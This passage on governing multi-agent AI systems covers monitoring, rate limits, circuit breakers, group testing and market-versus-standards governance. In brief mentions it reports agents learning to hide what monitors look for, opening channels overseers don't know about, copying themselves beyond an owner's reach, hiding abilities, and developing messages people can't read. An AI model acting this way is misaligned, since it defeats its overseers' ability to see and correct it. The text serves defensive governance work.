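Monitoring prices also requires looking beyond a single seller. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after stations adopted pricing programs. Nobody could have found this pattern in the records of a single station.

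A marketplace operator can monitor a population because every trade passes through its systems. Separate firms would have to agree to pool their data, and on the open internet no one can collect it. Population monitoring also misses channels that nobody knows about, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July. And nobody can tell from a pattern in prices whether the agents adjusted to one another or responded to the same outside cause.

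Monitoring can make agents harder to monitor if developers use the results in training. Agents that are rewarded when a monitor finds no problems may learn to hide what it looks for. Reid and colleagues therefore advise against using a monitor's scores in training.

### Rate limits and circuit breakers

A rate limit caps how often one agent can act or how much it can spend. Owners can set one for their own agents, and a venue can set one for every agent that uses it. Rate limits reduce the damage a single faulty agent can do, but they don't cap the total across agents. A thousand agents that may each send ten requests a minute can still send 10,000 a minute together, and an owner with ten identities gets ten allowances.

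A circuit breaker slows or pauses a group's activity once some measure of the total passes a threshold. Suppose thousands of shopping agents look for the cheapest insurance. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and they all switch to it. The insurer can't handle the demand and raises its price, so they all move to the next cheapest. A breaker could pause switching when too many customers move within an hour. A compulsory delay between choosing and switching would also help by giving insurers and regulators time to react.

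Setting the threshold is difficult. If it is too low, the breaker interrupts ordinary business, and if it is too high, the breaker trips only after the harm has occurred. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers for breakers on shared resources secret, so that agents can't stay just below them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, by contrast, published their rules so that firms would know what to avoid. Both approaches can be right, because a penalty deters only agents that know about it, while a breaker has to work even when nobody is trying to comply.

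A breaker also stops only its own platform. If a malicious tool spreads through several marketplaces, no single operator can halt them all, and an operator that tried might have no legal protection against claims over the interruption.

### Testing the whole group

Agents that pass tests individually can still fail together, so the group also has to be tested as a whole. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents in a closed environment and gradually making the environment more realistic. Testers can also cause faults on purpose, for example by switching off one agent or giving two agents contradictory data, and see whether the group recovers.

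The test should include a hostile agent. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which a single persuasive adversary lowered the accuracy of a group's debate by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Rare failures require many runs. If a group fails in 1% of runs, independently, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 runs is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Raising this to 95% takes about 300 runs. Each run may involve many agents over a long period, so the tests can become very expensive.

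Firms can agree to test their agents together. Otherwise, each has to guess how the others' agents behave. Testing also has to continue after release, because results go out of date. A booking agent may pass its tests in a market with a few competitors and face dozens six months later.

### Four practices that weaken between owners

Reid and colleagues examine four practices that these instruments support. The table shows how each practice becomes harder as the agents' owners share less governance.

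| Practice | One owner | Several owners under shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: tracing a result to agents and their principals | The owner can combine all the logs, though the cause may lie in the interaction. | Each firm has its own logs and needs shared identities to join them. | Many agents have no verifiable identity and can return under a new one. |
| Authorisation: ensuring that agents act within a principal's mandate | The owner can check and withdraw permission at each step. | A firm can't undo a mistaken deal without the other party or a dispute process. | If an agent copies itself to other computers, nobody may be able to stop every copy. |
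| Oversight: seeing what agents do and being able to intervene | The owner can see everything, but there may be too much to review. | Each firm sees only its own agents unless they share monitoring. | No one sees the whole population, and agents may develop messages that people can't read. |
| Evaluation: establishing that the system is fit for its purpose | The owner can test the complete group. | The firms have to test jointly or simulate one another's agents. | The other agents are unknown, may hide abilities and keep changing. |

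Even when a group of AI systems has a single owner, oversight can exist in name only, because reviewers who approve hundreds of actions a day tend to stop checking them properly. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the review queue and measuring how many the reviewers find.

### Controlled markets or voluntary standards

Two proposals are meant to restore some of this control when agents have many owners. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "sandbox economy", in which agents trade with one another in linked digital markets whose designers limit how far events inside can affect the world outside. For example, a designer might cap how much money agents can move out in a day. These limits have to be set in advance because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react.

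Reid and colleagues call the alternative polycentric governance. Owners voluntarily adopt overlapping standards for identity, reputation and safe tools, and no central authority runs the system. Agents look for others that follow the same standards, check that they do, and can refuse to deal with the rest.

One objection to both is that nobody can make agents comply. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, with Harry Law, 2026) gives the example of a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a catch. If nothing happens to those ten, fewer boats will turn back next time.

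Supporters of voluntary standards can reply that the other participants do the enforcing. Suppose each trade is worth $v$ to an agent, following a rule costs it $c$ per trade, and a share $p$ of its possible partners refuse to deal with agents that break the rule. A compliant agent earns $v - c$ from each possible partner, and a non-compliant one earns $(1-p)v$ on average. Compliance pays if

$$p > \frac{c}{v}$$

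If following a rule costs 5% of a trade's value, only slightly more than 5% of partners need to insist on it. Voluntary standards can therefore work for rules that cost little, such as carrying a verifiable identity. But for the fishermen, restraint meant giving up their whole catch, so $c/v$ was 1, and refusing to buy that day's fish wouldn't have been enough. This reply also assumes that partners can detect violations and are willing to lose trades themselves.

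A rule that is cheap to follow can spread without enforcement. Let's Encrypt issues free certificates that let websites encrypt their traffic, and encryption became nearly universal without a central authority to compel it. Reid and colleagues point out that no comparable issuer exists for AI agents. They also know of no working reputation system that both resists fake identities and encourages negative reports.

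The operator of a controlled market can check every trade inside it and exclude anyone who breaks the rules, which makes $p$ equal to 1. Agents could still trade elsewhere, but the operator has some power over them if they need something that only the market provides, such as customers or a way to pay. Payment companies are already close to this position. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase.

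This reply leaves open who controls the operator, which may profit from lax rules or favour its own agents. Public rules and a log that outsiders can inspect would make abuse easier to detect, but a regulator or court would still have to act on the evidence.

A controlled market is the better choice when violations are profitable and agents depend on a service that someone can withhold. Voluntary standards can reach agents that only exchange information and never use a market. The two can also support each other. If a marketplace admits only agents with a recognised identity, owners have a reason to get one for their agents before the standard is widespread.
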